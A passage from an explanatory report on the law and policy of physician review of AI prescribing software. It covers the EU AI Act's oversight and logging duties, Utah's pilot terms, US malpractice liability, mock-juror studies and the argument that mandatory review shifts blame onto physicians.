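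The FDA has not settled the matter in its guidance, which, according to Covington, does not address consumer-facing tools. Utah cannot settle it either, because the Utah office states that its agreements apply only to state rules and do not affect the FDA's authority over medical software. A company could therefore comply fully with its Utah agreement and still need FDA clearance.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Federal law would then no longer require a human prescriber for that system. Utah's pilots have the state's permission, but every prescription carries a physician's name.

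The bill has little prospect of passing. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it on January 7, 2025, and it was referred to a House committee that day. No later action is recorded, and Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The European Union's rules for oversight and logs

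The European Union's AI Act regulates the review step more directly, through duties that apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and the vast majority of AI medical devices need this assessment. Software that recommends drugs and doses would probably be high-risk under this rule.

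Three articles matter most for a review gate. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the clinic the "deployer":

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Developer | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 14, human oversight | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
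| 26, use | Clinic | Assign competent, trained reviewers with authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs |

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move their start date for these devices to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

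Systems already on the market by the 2028 date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may be short-lived for prescribing software because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which may affect some public hospitals. The rules could also change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

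According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a clinic must suspend the system and tell the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health. An employer must also inform affected workers, which would include the reviewing physicians, before introducing such a system. The clinic must keep the logs for at least six months, but that is too short for physician review, because a patient may sue years after the prescription.

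### What "effective" oversight requires

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that a developer cannot satisfy Article 14 just by giving notice that AI can be wrong and that people tend to trust it too much. Because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, the paper argues that authorities should ask whether the developer's measures work. This is a scholarly reading rather than a court ruling, but it fits the evidence that training alone does not prevent automation bias.

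Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties, although the clinic controls the reviewers' workload, working conditions and much of their training. They therefore read Article 26 as requiring the clinic to address the causes of automation bias that it controls. Under that reading, a clinic that gives each physician 200 reviews a day could be in breach even if the review screen is well designed.

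Proving a breach would be hard. One bad approval rarely shows automation bias, because a careful physician can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of many decisions. The experts would also need to know the right decisions, which are often disputed. Test cases largely avoid that problem, so they could become some of the best evidence for or against a clinic.

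*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organizations will offer only an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her intervention, whom she can call, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Under a strict rule against automation bias, a developer who fears a fine might design the screen to encourage rejections, and patients would then wait longer for drugs they need. A clinic should therefore be able to show how often its physicians reject correct suggestions as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

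### Who answers for a wrong decision

In the United States, a patient who sues a physician generally has to prove that the physician did not act as a reasonably careful physician would have, and that this caused the harm. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example by assigning too few physicians to review the AI's suggestions. The law on claims against software developers is less settled, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A developer may also argue that it warned the physician and that the decision was the physician's.

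The table gives a rough view of who would be most exposed. State laws and the facts of each case could change any of these answers:

| What happened | Physician | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved a lithium increase although the screen showed failing kidneys | Strong claim | Usually answers for its employee | Possible claim over the dose |
| She approved it because the software showed an old, normal test as current | Weaker claim, unless a careful physician would have checked | Possible claim if it knew of the fault | Strong claim |
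| She missed the kidney result with 60 reviews to finish in an hour | Still exposed | Strong claim over staffing | Depends on the design |
| She rejected a suitable anticoagulant without good reason, and the patient had a stroke | Strong claim if the drug would probably have prevented it | Usually answers for its employee | Little basis for a claim |

The review log can help the physician, as in the second case, where it would show that the software gave her the wrong test. It can also hurt her, as in the fourth, where it would show that she rejected the right answer.

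European patients will soon find it easier to bring liability claims against the developer. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the European Commission abandoned a planned AI liability law in February 2025, but that member states must adopt a revised product liability law by December 9, 2026. The new law expressly covers software and can require a company to disclose evidence. It also lets a court presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

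### Utah's named physician

The Utah office requires every prescription in its pilots to carry a physician's name and license. Before enrolling any patients, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or set aside its own money for claims. It may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of use, and patients keep their ordinary right to sue.

The insurance condition is valuable because an ordinary policy might not cover harm from an AI suggestion. Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. But insurance is useful only if the policy limit is high enough, and a company that insures itself may run out of money.

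Doctronic's agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its service. The company must also protect the state office and the licensing division from the cost of claims arising from its work. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must report any harm to users and any lawsuits over the pilot.

The named physician's role changes during the pilot. Once advance review ends, the Utah office allows her to approve renewals "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system," so her name can appear on a prescription she has never seen. If that prescription harms the patient, a court may have to consider whether physicians set the protocol carefully, since she made no decision about that patient. Utah's terms ensure that the patient has someone to sue, but they do not settle how the physician and the company should divide liability.

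### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

There is little case law on physicians who follow or reject AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story about a drug dose that harmed a patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice.

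When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician more favorably if she accepted it. When it recommended an unusual dose, she got no comparable benefit from rejecting it and giving the standard dose. Participants favored both giving standard care and following the AI, and a physician who rejected unusual advice did only the first.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave participants stories in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too.

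Both results give a physician a legal reason to agree with the software. During mandatory review, that could add to automation bias, because a rejection that turns out badly looks worse than an approval that does. The evidence is limited, though, because participants read short summaries and decided alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Many malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury.

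### The argument that review shifts the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them rather than on the way automation had shaped their job.

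Applied to a review gate, the argument has four premises:

1. A law or contract requires a physician to approve the software's riskier suggestions.
2. She often cannot recognize the errors, or lacks the time, information or authority to stop them.
3. When a patient comes to harm, people look first to whoever approved the prescription.
4. People should answer only for harm that they had a fair chance to prevent.

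If all four hold, required review makes the physician take blame that belongs to the people who built the software or set up the queue.

The first premise is true by design, but the second, that the physician had a fair chance to prevent the error, holds only for some errors. Most physicians in Festor's simulation stopped extreme doses, so a physician who approves a tenfold overdose has usually had a fair chance to prevent it. She has almost no chance of catching an error when the relevant kidney test is at another hospital. The harder cases are plausible errors that a careful reviewer could find in ten minutes but not in two.

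The third premise has the weakest evidence. Elish's cases show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does, and the mock-jury studies did not ask people to divide blame between a physician and a developer. Much of the fourth premise is already law, because a physician who acted carefully has a defense against a negligence claim. She may still face years of litigation and a licensing investigation before she clears her name.

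*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it makes faulty software seem safe enough to use. If he is right, mandatory review could increase harm by leading a clinic to adopt software it would otherwise have refused. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. A clinic could do much the same by running test cases before launch.

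### The case for a named, answerable physician

Supporters of review can reply that removing the physician may leave nobody accountable. A patient can find a named physician, complain to her licensing board and seek compensation through her insurance, while a software company may be hard to sue or may go bankrupt. A physician who is accountable for the result also has a reason to review suggestions carefully and to refuse to work with software she considers unsafe. If enough physicians refused, a company that needed their sign-off would have to improve its product or its review process.

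The argument about remedies is strong, but it supports requiring an insured party to pay, and that party could be the company. The argument about incentives is less certain because evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is limited. Fear of blame can also lead a physician to reject good suggestions or, if the mock-jury studies are right, to approve bad ones.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes giving the software company an incentive to maintain oversight by having it promise a large payment if that oversight fails. Customers cannot tell from good results whether anyone at the company could still catch a bad one, but a company with no real oversight would find the promise too expensive to make. The idea is still theoretical, and some courts might refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss.

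Whether the reviewing physician protects patients or mainly takes the blame for errors depends on her working conditions. The case for naming her as the reviewer holds only if she has the relevant facts, enough time and the freedom to reject suggestions without a penalty, and if the company also pays for its own faults. The argument that review shifts blame onto her is strongest when those conditions are absent. A clinic can measure most of them, and a physician can ask for the results before she agrees to be named.

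She can also ask for terms such as these in her contract:

The physician is liable for decisions that a careful physician would not have made with the same information. The clinic limits how many suggestions she reviews each day, gives her access to the full record and does not penalize her for how often she rejects them. The developer pays for harm caused by faults in its software, including outdated or missing data that the screen did not flag. The clinic and the developer both carry insurance that explicitly covers AI suggestions. If the software issues a prescription that no physician has reviewed, the prescription must say so next to her name.

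A contract like this divides costs only among those who sign it, so the patient could still sue any of them.
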